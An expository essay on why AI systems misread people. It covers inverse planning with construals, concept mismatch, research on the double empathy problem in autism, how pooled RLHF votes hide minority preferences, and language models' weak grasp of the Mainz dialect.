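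The hard case was the walker who preferred pink and didn't understand notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods did about equally well with the other three kinds of walker.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. The joint model's inferences correlated with people's answers at 0.97, and the standard model's at 0.76. Each correlation covers only four scenarios, too few to tell the two apart with any confidence. Nearly all the difference comes from the hard case, where most people agreed with the joint model and 30 of the 100 made the same mistake as the standard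 model.

The participants also had help. The instructions told them that a walker always picks her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that she may not be paying attention to notches. They also had to say whether each walker realized she could walk through the notches. So most people can take someone's construal into account after a researcher has pointed it out, but the study is weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted.

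The joint model had the same advantage, because its designers had told it which construals were possible. Rane and colleagues say such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in the real world, where people can overlook countless things.

### What the error bound shows

The same paper gives a formula for how much a system can lose by ignoring construals. It compares two systems that learn from Alice how to act. One takes her construal into account and the other assumes that she sees the city as it is. Their total rewards in the real city can differ by at most

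γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. D measures the biggest mismatch between where an action leads and where Alice thinks it leads. It is 0 if she is right about where every action leads, and 2 if some action is certain to take her to one place and she is certain it would take her to another.

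The formula is an upper bound, so the largest error it allows grows rapidly with the mismatch, but the actual error may be zero. For example, D is 2 whether Alice is wrong about the passage to the bakery or about a door on the far side of town, but in the second case the system may still read her intentions correctly. The formula therefore doesn't establish Rane and colleagues' conclusion that the risk itself grows rapidly with the mismatch.

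In a case like Alice's, the bound is too loose to be useful. If γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and D = 2, the formula allows a difference of 180. But with these values every system earns a total between −10 and 10, so two systems can never differ by more than 20. The bound rules something out only when D is below about 0.22, which means that Alice's beliefs about where each action leads are wrong by no more than 11 percentage points. The simulation of the hard case, rather than the bound, shows that the error can happen.

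### Inferring what someone overlooks

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed that the system already knows what a driver wants, and had it infer what she tends to overlook. In their model, a driver chooses a construal, or simplified picture of the situation, by weighing how well she would drive with it against how many objects she would have to keep in mind. Habit also influences her choice. They suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks out for ice, while someone from southern California may not.

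An AI system can systematically misread people who picture a situation differently than it does. Two drivers may want exactly the same things but take different routes on an icy road because only one has noticed the ice. A system that assumes both noticed it has to explain the difference by what they want. If people from warm places are less likely to notice ice, the system may wrongly conclude that they don't mind skidding.

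Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a simulated driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice. They generated 100 trips, gave the method her real goals, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the randomness and short-sightedness in its model of her. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed only the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

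When the human model fits behavior badly, the designer can tell that something in the model is wrong. Alice's weekday trips don't reveal the error, because "she prefers fast food" predicts them very well.

Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the new method estimated habits about ice and traffic cones well, but did worse on habits about parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and only 10 for hitting a cone, so they paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits were, and their driving revealed less about those habits. The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, with road scenes recorded by the company Waymo, and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver. Nobody has yet tested it on human drivers' habits, and the researchers had listed the possible habits in advance.

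A real assistant would know neither what a person wants nor what she has noticed. Having to infer both brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the more of her behaviour can be explained by how she pictures the situation, the less the assistant can learn from it about what she wants. In the table above, the two rows in which Alice doesn't know the passage end up with the same probability, and further weekday trips would never make one more probable than the other.

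Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on a short list of possibilities. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, notes that Bayesian methods typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Its method represents each possible intention as a small computer program, which allows far more variety. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of a person's beliefs and goals and adjusts it as it goes. Such systems are less likely to leave out the right explanation, but they still have to generate it themselves.

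### From missing facts to different concepts

Alice and the observer would draw the same map of the city, except that one would mark a door as open and the other as locked. People's frames can also differ in ways that are harder to show on a map.

Conventions are the easier case. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) discusses two people who share their dishes at a meal. A standard model would infer that each of them wanted to taste several things. The paper adds their relationship to the model as part of the situation, which, like a locked door, makes some actions harder than others. Sharing may then reflect their closeness rather than a wish for variety. The same approach could help the office assistant. If a bare "do this by noon" would feel rude to the user, a model that accounts for this can explain why she wrote "whenever you have time" about an urgent contract.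 However, the designer has to know that the convention exists.

Differences in concepts are harder to correct. Suppose a household robot classifies plates only as clean or dirty, but the family it works for keeps separate plates for meat and dairy. A clean plate can then be the wrong plate. The robot represents all clean plates as the same, so none of its possible reward functions can express what the family wants. Watching the family for longer won't help, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the possibilities the robot already has. The robot might learn that blue plates go in the left cupboard, but that rule would work only until somebody bought new plates.

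The joint formula can handle a person who pictures the situation differently only if her picture is among those the system can form. Banerjee and colleagues' version is narrower because each construal consists of objects from the true situation, so it can't represent a person who sees something the system doesn't. In practice, the "true situation" in these formulas is the system's own picture, which may leave out something the person knows. For example, Alice may be avoiding the bakery because she knows it closes on Mondays, which the system's map doesn't show.

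A language model may pick the wrong concept even though it has a word for almost every concept a user might have. *Alignment Games* (2026) discusses requests to make a paragraph "more optimistic" or a document "clearer". An engineer who asks for a clearer manual may want more exact terms, while her manager wants fewer. The paper calls such differences "conceptual misalignment" when they matter to the task. It points out that the system usually doesn't state its interpretation, so the user often can't see the difference until she reads the result.

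Some evidence suggests that AI agents and people use the same words differently. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with posts from Reddit. The researchers matched five pairs of communities by topic, chose 15 concepts for each pair, and measured how far apart the typical contexts of each concept were. Agents and people organized their language differently even when nominally discussing the same thing, notably in communities that rely on personal and emotional language. This doesn't show that the agents misunderstand people, since a doctor may write about pain differently from a patient and still understand the patient very well.

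Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The Alice example supports a weaker claim, that an observer has to know how Alice pictures the city but doesn't have to picture it that way itself. If it did, it would also believe that the building was locked, and it couldn't tell her about the passage. The kitchen robot does need a concept it lacks, but it doesn't need to care about the difference between the plates for its own sake. It is also doubtful that concepts have to come first, because in the joint method the system infers the wish and the construal together, and its evidence about each depends on the other.

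### Misunderstanding that runs both ways

If the system's picture of the situation is only one of those involved, it may be misleading to say that the user is hard to understand. Autistic people have made this argument about themselves. Psychologists have often attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a weak "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and want. But according to The Transmitter's *Double empathy, explained*, the activist Jim Sinclair and others have argued since the 1990s that autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating conflict.

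Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, called this the "double empathy problem". When two people understand the world very differently, each finds the other hard to read, so the difficulty comes from the mismatch between them rather than from one person alone. In his view, non-autistic people's guesses about what an autistic person thinks or feels are often wildly inaccurate.

The difficulty is mutual, but autistic people run into it every day and non-autistic people only now and then. Milton suggests that many autistic people have learned a good deal about non-autistic society because they need to get by in it. Non-autistic people have little need to learn about autistic people unless they are close to one, and they can also decide that the autistic person is the problem.

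An office assistant that misreads polite requests puts its user in a similar position. She can learn to write "by noon", and she probably will because her contracts depend on it. The assistant will keep misreading everyone else who uses her old phrase, and its record will improve as people give up their own way of asking.

### Stories, puzzles and triangles

Researchers can test Milton's account by comparing how well different pairs of people understand each other. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person should do worst, whereas two autistic people should do worst if autistic people simply communicate badly.

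*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* describes a 2020 experiment by Crompton, Ropar and colleagues in which people passed on a story, as in the game of telephone. The story was about a bear's surreal adventure and had 30 details to remember. Of the nine chains of eight people, three were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. On average, people passed on 12.96 details in the autistic chains, 12.40 in the non-autistic chains, and only 8.92 in the mixed chains.

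This supports Milton less strongly than it appears to, because it rests on only three chains of each kind. A detail that one person drops is usually lost to everyone after her, so eight people in a chain are much less informative than eight separate tests. Every mixed chain also started with a non-autistic person, and these first speakers already passed on less than the first speakers in the other chains. According to the paper's regression coefficients, the mixed chains were about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic ones at the first position and 1.5 behind at the last, which means they lost details more slowly, although the paper describes them as losing details faster.

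Much of the gap therefore arose when three non-autistic first speakers each told the story to an autistic listener. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been nervous, or may have simplified the story to help the listener. If they simplified it, they misjudged what the listener could follow, even though nobody misunderstood a message. The first speakers may not account for the whole gap, because the mixed chains also kept a smaller share of what their first speaker passed on (52%, against 59% and 64% in the unmixed chains).

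Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and used a factual text as well as a story. The autistic chains again did about as well as the non-autistic ones overall, though they lost details of the story slightly faster. But this time the mixed chains did no worse. The evidence was about 8 to 1 for the story, and 125 to 1 for the factual text, in favour of a model that left out the type of chain.

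Speakers in the mixed and autistic chains reported almost equal rapport, and speakers in the non-autistic chains reported more.

Crompton and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. The new participants were more varied, so differences in age, gender or ethnicity may have mattered more than autism. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may be more likely to "mask", which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. Masking would be compatible with Milton's account, because the information would get through but the autistic person would bear the strain, though nobody measured it. For now, the larger study deserves more weight, and it doesn't support the idea that mixed pairs are worse at passing on a story.

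Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used the same kind of chain for a hands-on task, with people showing each other how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person, which corrects a weakness of the 2020 design. The mixed chains again did no worse than the others. However, the autistic groups in this and the other 2025 study have the same size, average age and gender balance, and appear to be the same people, which makes the two results less independent.

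Interpreting animated triangles is closer to working out what someone wants than repeating a story about a bear is. In a 2016 study, Edey and colleagues asked people to move two triangles to act out an interaction, such as one triangle surprising the other. Autistic and non-autistic people had similar trouble interpreting the other group's animations. The autistic participants had used jerkier movements, which may have meant something different to the non-autistic participants.

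*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this experiment with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. British non-autistic people again did worse with animations by autistic people, but in Japan the two groups did not differ. Schuster and colleagues think Japanese people may express less of what they feel through movement, in which case the task wouldn't measure the same thing there. The British difference also appeared when the triangles acted out plain actions, so it may have more to do with how people interpret movement than with how they infer mental states.

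Some cues may have opposite meanings for autistic and non-autistic people. A review, *Communication in Autistic Adults*, reports that non-autistic pairs felt more rapport when they looked at each other more and gave more signs of listening, such as nods, while autistic pairs felt more rapport when they did these things less. If this is right, a system that treats eye contact as a sign that a conversation is going well would misread autistic pairs in the same way that the office assistant misread "whenever you have time". But the evidence is thin, because the study behind it, *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, analysed only 63 people from the 2020 chains, 21 in each kind.

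### Is the idea too vague to test?

Livingston and colleagues, in *The double empathy problem* (2024), argue that researchers have defined the problem poorly and confused it with other things, so it is hard to tell which results would support or contradict it. They advise against using it in practice, for example in clinics, until the research is sounder. In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us*, the critics add that research on double empathy has focused on autism and neglected other differences that affect empathy, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its mainstream assumptions, which they consider fallacious and unjust.

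Both sides may be right. The chain experiments, including the large one, are evidence against the old assumption that autistic people communicate badly with everyone. But it is also becoming hard to say what evidence would count against the double empathy problem. *All the workplace is a stage* suggests that two neurodivergent people (a broader group that includes autistic people) may still misunderstand each other because they feel pressure to meet the majority's norms even when they are together. That may well be true, but if misunderstanding in mixed pairs supports the theory and misunderstanding in matched pairs is compatible with it, experiments that compare the two can't refute it.

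It would be easier to test the narrower claim that people misread each other only on cues whose meaning they learned differently. The British results with triangles fit this claim. So do the later story chains, since the original bear story deliberately had nothing inherently social in it and the 2025 version closely matched it in length and difficulty.

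## How pooled feedback hides what a minority wants

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled votes of many raters, without identifying who cast each vote. If a minority of raters wants something different from the rest, the pooled data shows only that people sometimes disagree.

### From votes to scores

From raters' votes between pairs of answers, a reward model works out a score, u, for each answer. It assumes that the votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

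P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The formula predicts votes using only the difference between two answers' scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the votes, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the actual votes as probable as possible. If A and B are the only answers and A wins 80% of the votes, A's score ends up about 1.39 points higher than B's.

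A could win 80% of the votes in two ways. Every rater might mildly prefer A and pick B one time in five, or four raters in five might always pick A while the fifth always picks B. The formula treats both cases as if they were the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the formula implicitly assumes all raters share the same preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's votes but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions she followed, the day of the week, and her passing errors of judgement. Information in the prompt is not hidden. If a student mentions there that her family earns very little, the reward model can learn that requests like hers call for different answers.

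### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model that ignores hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. The result holds if raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the number of votes is unlimited, and the model can give any answer any score.

The proof starts from the scores that best fit the votes. With these scores, the formula must predict as many wins for each answer as that answer actually got, since otherwise a slightly higher or lower score would fit better. Now suppose A has a higher Borda count than B but no higher score. The formula gives a higher-scoring answer a better chance against every opponent, so it would predict no more wins for A than for B. But A won more, so the predictions can't match the results for both. A must therefore have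 the higher score. The proof still works when developers add a small penalty for extreme scores, as they often do.

Voters in a Borda count election can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive.

A single ranking can also hide the fact that no sensible ranking exists. Suppose raters fall into three equally large groups. The first ranks three answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that no single set of scores can represent such a cycle. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Borda count gives all three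 answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent between them.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users which answers they find helpful. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

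Their example has no numbers, so the ones in this table are invented. Utility measures how much an answer is worth to a user.

| | Share of users | Grant information | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to higher-income students | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Borda count | | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The grant information has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, and the other content has an average utility of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If every student votes for the answer she prefers, the grant information gets 20% of the votes and the other content gets 80%. Each answer's score is its average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie, so the grant information scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 and the other content scores (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. The reward model therefore ranks the other content first, even though its average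 utility is lower. The ranking would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because each would still have only one vote.

A better way of counting votes doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations that each split their votes equally between answers A and B. In both, A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Any method that uses only the votes has to rank the answers the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

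In the earlier example of uneven attention, the best of three answers lost even though most raters were right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that differences in taste can have the same effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count ranks answers by average utility if the differences between people behave like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The college case breaks this condition because the grant information divides users far more than the other content does, so the case does not show that the Borda count is usually wrong.

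### How much pooling can cost

Real voters are less consistent than the students above, and their inconsistency partly reveals how strongly they feel. Suppose each student's own votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities in the table as her scores. A higher-income student then votes for the other content only 73% of the time, while a low-income student almost always votes for the grant. The grant's share of the vote rises from 20% to about 41.5%, but it still loses.

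*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses cases like this one. It shows that, under certain assumptions about the answers raters compare, standard training finds a weighted average of people's utilities, in which a person gets more weight if her votes are less predictable. If she picks one answer with probability p, her vote has variance p(1 − p). This is about 0.20 for someone who picks her favourite 73% of the time, but only 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time, so people with stronger preferences get less weight.

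Their alternative, the sign estimator, uses only which answer in each pair gets more than half the votes. It ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, with as many people far above it as far below. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, it ranked 8% of pairs differently from the population's true preferences, compared with 12% for the standard method. It wouldn't help the low-income students, though, because a small group with a strong preference makes the differences asymmetric.

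Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single set of scores as belonging to a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone. They measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average that a method actually achieves. In the college case this is 2.0 / 0.8 = 2.5. A method's "distortion" is the highest value that this ratio can take for any population. Even with unlimited users, if each casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

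(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Here utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people vote for what is worth more to them. The inconsistent students above correspond to β = 10, which gives a limit of about 5. This means that for some populations, even the best method could achieve only about a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, reaches this limit. The distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice as high for large β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as is normal. But these guarantees are about the average user. With only two answers to choose from, Nash learning would also side with the higher-income majority.

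### Whose ten is worth more?

The claim that the chatbot should mention the grant depends on comparing utilities between people. Votes don't show that the grant information is worth ten times as much to a low-income student as the other content is to a richer one. If we divided all of the low-income student's utilities by 100, she would vote the same way, but the average would favour the other content. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons between people mean anything.

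One reply is that using the Borda count also involves comparing how much different people have at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's place in her ranking. With two answers, everyone's favourite counts as 0.75 and the other as 0.25, so the gap is the same for a student who could lose her chance of going to college and for one who has to skip a paragraph. A developer who uses the Borda count assumes that these two students have the same amount at stake.

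We also have evidence besides votes about what is at stake, such as what college costs and what the student's family earns. This evidence won't give us an exact 10, but we only need to know that the grant information is worth more than 4 to a low-income student. Above 4, it has the higher average with these shares of users.

Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but it doesn't by itself fix the scale for measuring each person's. Giving strong preferences more weight is also risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, and anyone who knew that intensity counted would have a reason to exaggerate. I think the comparison is easy in the college case and the reply succeeds. The comparison is harder when two groups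 both say that an answer matters enormously to them and there is little other evidence.

### A misreading or a choice about whom to serve

Suppose a low-income student asks a chatbot to help her plan for college. She doesn't mention money, and the chatbot leaves out a grant for low-income students. If it did so because it assumed she wanted what most users want, it misread her. In that case, telling it her family's income should change the answer. But she may not know that her income matters, especially if she has never heard of the grant.

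Now suppose the developer has to print one leaflet for all students, with room for only one topic. Leaving out the grant is then a choice about whom to serve, no matter how well the developer understands the students.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any single answer, or fixed mix of answers, gives an average utility of one half. A system that can tell the two types of user apart can give everyone their favourite and achieve an average of 1. A chatbot can answer each user differently, so much of what looks like a conflict between its users comes from not knowing which of them is asking.

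Brodkey and colleagues also propose a training method that uses groups named in advance. It protects every group at once, including groups that overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the method comes close to the best possible result for that group, provided it has enough votes and is free to give that answer. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The method needs to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. (Personalised models, which adapt to individual users, raise further problems of cost and privacy.)

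A developer who pools anonymous votes commits to one balance between people, perhaps without realising that this favours anyone, and nobody has to defend the choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows, for a simplified reward model, that anonymous training can reach at most one outcome, whichever questions the developer puts to raters. If the developer can weight individual raters' votes, the same training can reach the outcome for any chosen balance between people.

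So both problems may contribute to the chatbot leaving out the grant. The developer chose a method that favours the majority, and the chatbot then treats each new user as part of that majority.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to find out where hidden context matters. Their reward model estimates a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

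Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. A wide spread brings the predicted vote closer to 50–50 even when the means are far apart. Another version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced utilities. Either way, the spread should reflect disagreement that would remain with unlimited data. The method first worked in a small artificial test. Answers there had predictable utilities up to a certain point and depended on a hidden coin flip beyond it, and the model gave wide spreads only to the answers beyond that point.

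The main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The hidden context was which standard the rater had used. At first, the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. So Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

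They then measured how much of the variation in utility came from the answers themselves and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the bell-curve version, the answers' share was 0.89 with helpfulness votes alone and 0.77 with harmlessness votes alone, but only 0.53 with both together. The method had detected that the data mixed two standards, even though its input did not include that information.

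Another test measured how often the reward models preferred harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. When the ten-value version judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

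The experiment shows that the method can detect a hidden difference in instructions. Nobody varied the raters, so we don't know from this experiment whether the method can detect groups of raters who want different things. The method also doesn't identify the cause of a wide spread, which could be income, culture, careless voting or two readings of the same instruction. A wide spread around the grant information would give the developer a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't show that low-income students are the ones who want it.

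Judging answers by their lowest scores, as a cautious system does, could also hurt the minority. This works well when low scores signal possible harm, but the grant information gets its low scores from students who merely find it useless. A cautious system might avoid it as divisive and so drop the answer that the low-income students need.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), votes between pairs of answers can't reveal what hidden types of rater there are. To identify them, developers would need rankings of three or more answers. For example, half of a population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another population, half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Votes on every pair split evenly in both populations, although B is the natural compromise in the first and C in the second. A full ranking from each rater would distinguish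 the two populations.

It also helps to have several people rate the same answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models that output a single score gave similar scores to answers raters agreed on and answers that divided them. Models that learned a distribution of scores from multiple ratings could identify the divisive answers.

A split vote doesn't prove that people want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some votes express a weak preference that depends on the context, or no preference at all. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses the opposite risk, that developers dismiss disagreement as error when more than one answer is acceptable. Developers can begin to tell settled preferences from random votes by asking the same raters again later, since random votes will change more often.

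### Who the raters are, and what developers do with their ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how raters' backgrounds affect a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters gave the same answer different ratings in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters 44% more than White raters did.

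The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. Copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

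These results show that the choice of raters changes how a model behaves, but not that any group got a model that suited it better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, so "more emotionally aware" means more aware by that model's standard. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If conservatives and liberals mean different things by emotional awareness, a single judge's scores can't show whose standard the new model meets. Members of each group also disagreed considerably with each other about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

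How the developers handled disagreement mattered more than which group they asked. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

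Using every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. This may be partly because it provides more training data, and requiring full agreement discards most of the answers. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This is probably because an average preserves some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. This may also be why five-point scales reduced toxicity 22% more than a choice between agreeing and disagreeing.

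Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their evidence supports this for toxicity, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily understand minorities better. For example, a lower toxicity score wouldn't help a low-income student who needs to hear about a grant.

### One word, several requests

Asking people what they want in their own words avoids some of the limits of votes, but the answers are harder to interpret. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions about AI and their conversations with chatbots. Participants from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave.

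Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for it only used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained themselves wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources, expert consensus, or peer-reviewed claims. Some wanted to hear the truth even if it was unpopular, and objected to "censorship" or "political correctness".

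These requests can conflict. Suppose two users tell a chatbot to be truthful and then ask whether a herbal remedy works. The first wants the medical consensus, and the second wants to hear from people who disagree with it. A chatbot that gives both users the consensus has misread the second, even though it did what most people would mean by "truthful". *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to the original dataset, also separates requests for factual truth from requests not to lie and requests to admit uncertainty. A chatbot could satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others.

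But an unhappy user has not always been misunderstood. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe someone who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. The chatbots may have correctly inferred what this person wanted to hear. If so, giving an accurate answer anyway was a decision about how to serve the user.

Other requests directly conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI model should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% wanted it to be less so. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Many people also made exceptions, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and a vote between two answers doesn't record those exceptions or the reasons for them.

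Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a friendly or caring AI, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these patterns as ideas for further research because they tested many characteristics without prior hypotheses. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote down what first came to mind. The counts are also approximate, since two people who sorted the same answers into values agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

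The study supports the claim that people can use one word to express several different wishes. Its stronger claim, that RLHF fails to capture these wishes, is plausible but untested, because nobody trained a reward model on the answers. A reward model might learn to favor answers that rely on experts for medical questions and answers that present several sides for political ones. It couldn't learn that two people want different answers to the same question unless it had some information about them.

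It is hard to say how much asking people what they want would help. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who put a high priority on a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But their priorities were a poor guide to which measurable features, such as length, they rewarded. Specific complaints were more informative, and people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

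Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole pool improved them by 1.11. This suggests that ignoring who is voting does not cause most errors in predicting votes. However, half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate an individual's tastes well. A small average gain can also hide a large gain for a few people, as it did for the indirect speakers in the urgency example.

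## How dialect and fluency change what a model understands

A reward model trained on anonymous votes can't identify which raters belong to a minority. A chatbot often has more information about its users, because people who write in dialect or are still learning English show it in almost every message. It may still misunderstand them, or it may understand them and give them worse answers anyway. Most studies compare only the answers, so they can't distinguish between these two problems.

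### Words the model doesn't know

A model's failure to understand dialect is easiest to demonstrate with single words. In the German city of Mainz, "Schimmes" means hunger and a "Rachebutzer" is a sour wine. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) collected 2,351 such words from a 1966 dictionary and asked 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to define most of them. The models defined 4.24% correctly on average, and the best defined 6.27%. The same models correctly defined 86.89% of a sample of English words.

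The English result shows that the models can do this kind of task, but the English test differs from the Mainz test in both language and use of dialect, so a test with Standard German words would have been a better comparison. German itself is probably not the main problem, because a model specialized in German scored only 4.81% on the Mainz words. The age of the dictionary is a bigger concern. It includes a word for the members of a cavalry troop, and Bui and colleagues report that the dialect has been losing its distinctive words for decades. Nobody gave the test to people in Mainz, many of whom might also fail it.

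The models also saw each word on its own. If someone writes that she has terrible Schimmes and asks what she can cook in ten minutes, a model can help her without knowing the word. The study therefore shows that models lack the vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how often this would make them misread someone from Mainz. Even when the researchers showed the best model 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings, its accuracy rose only to 9.24%.

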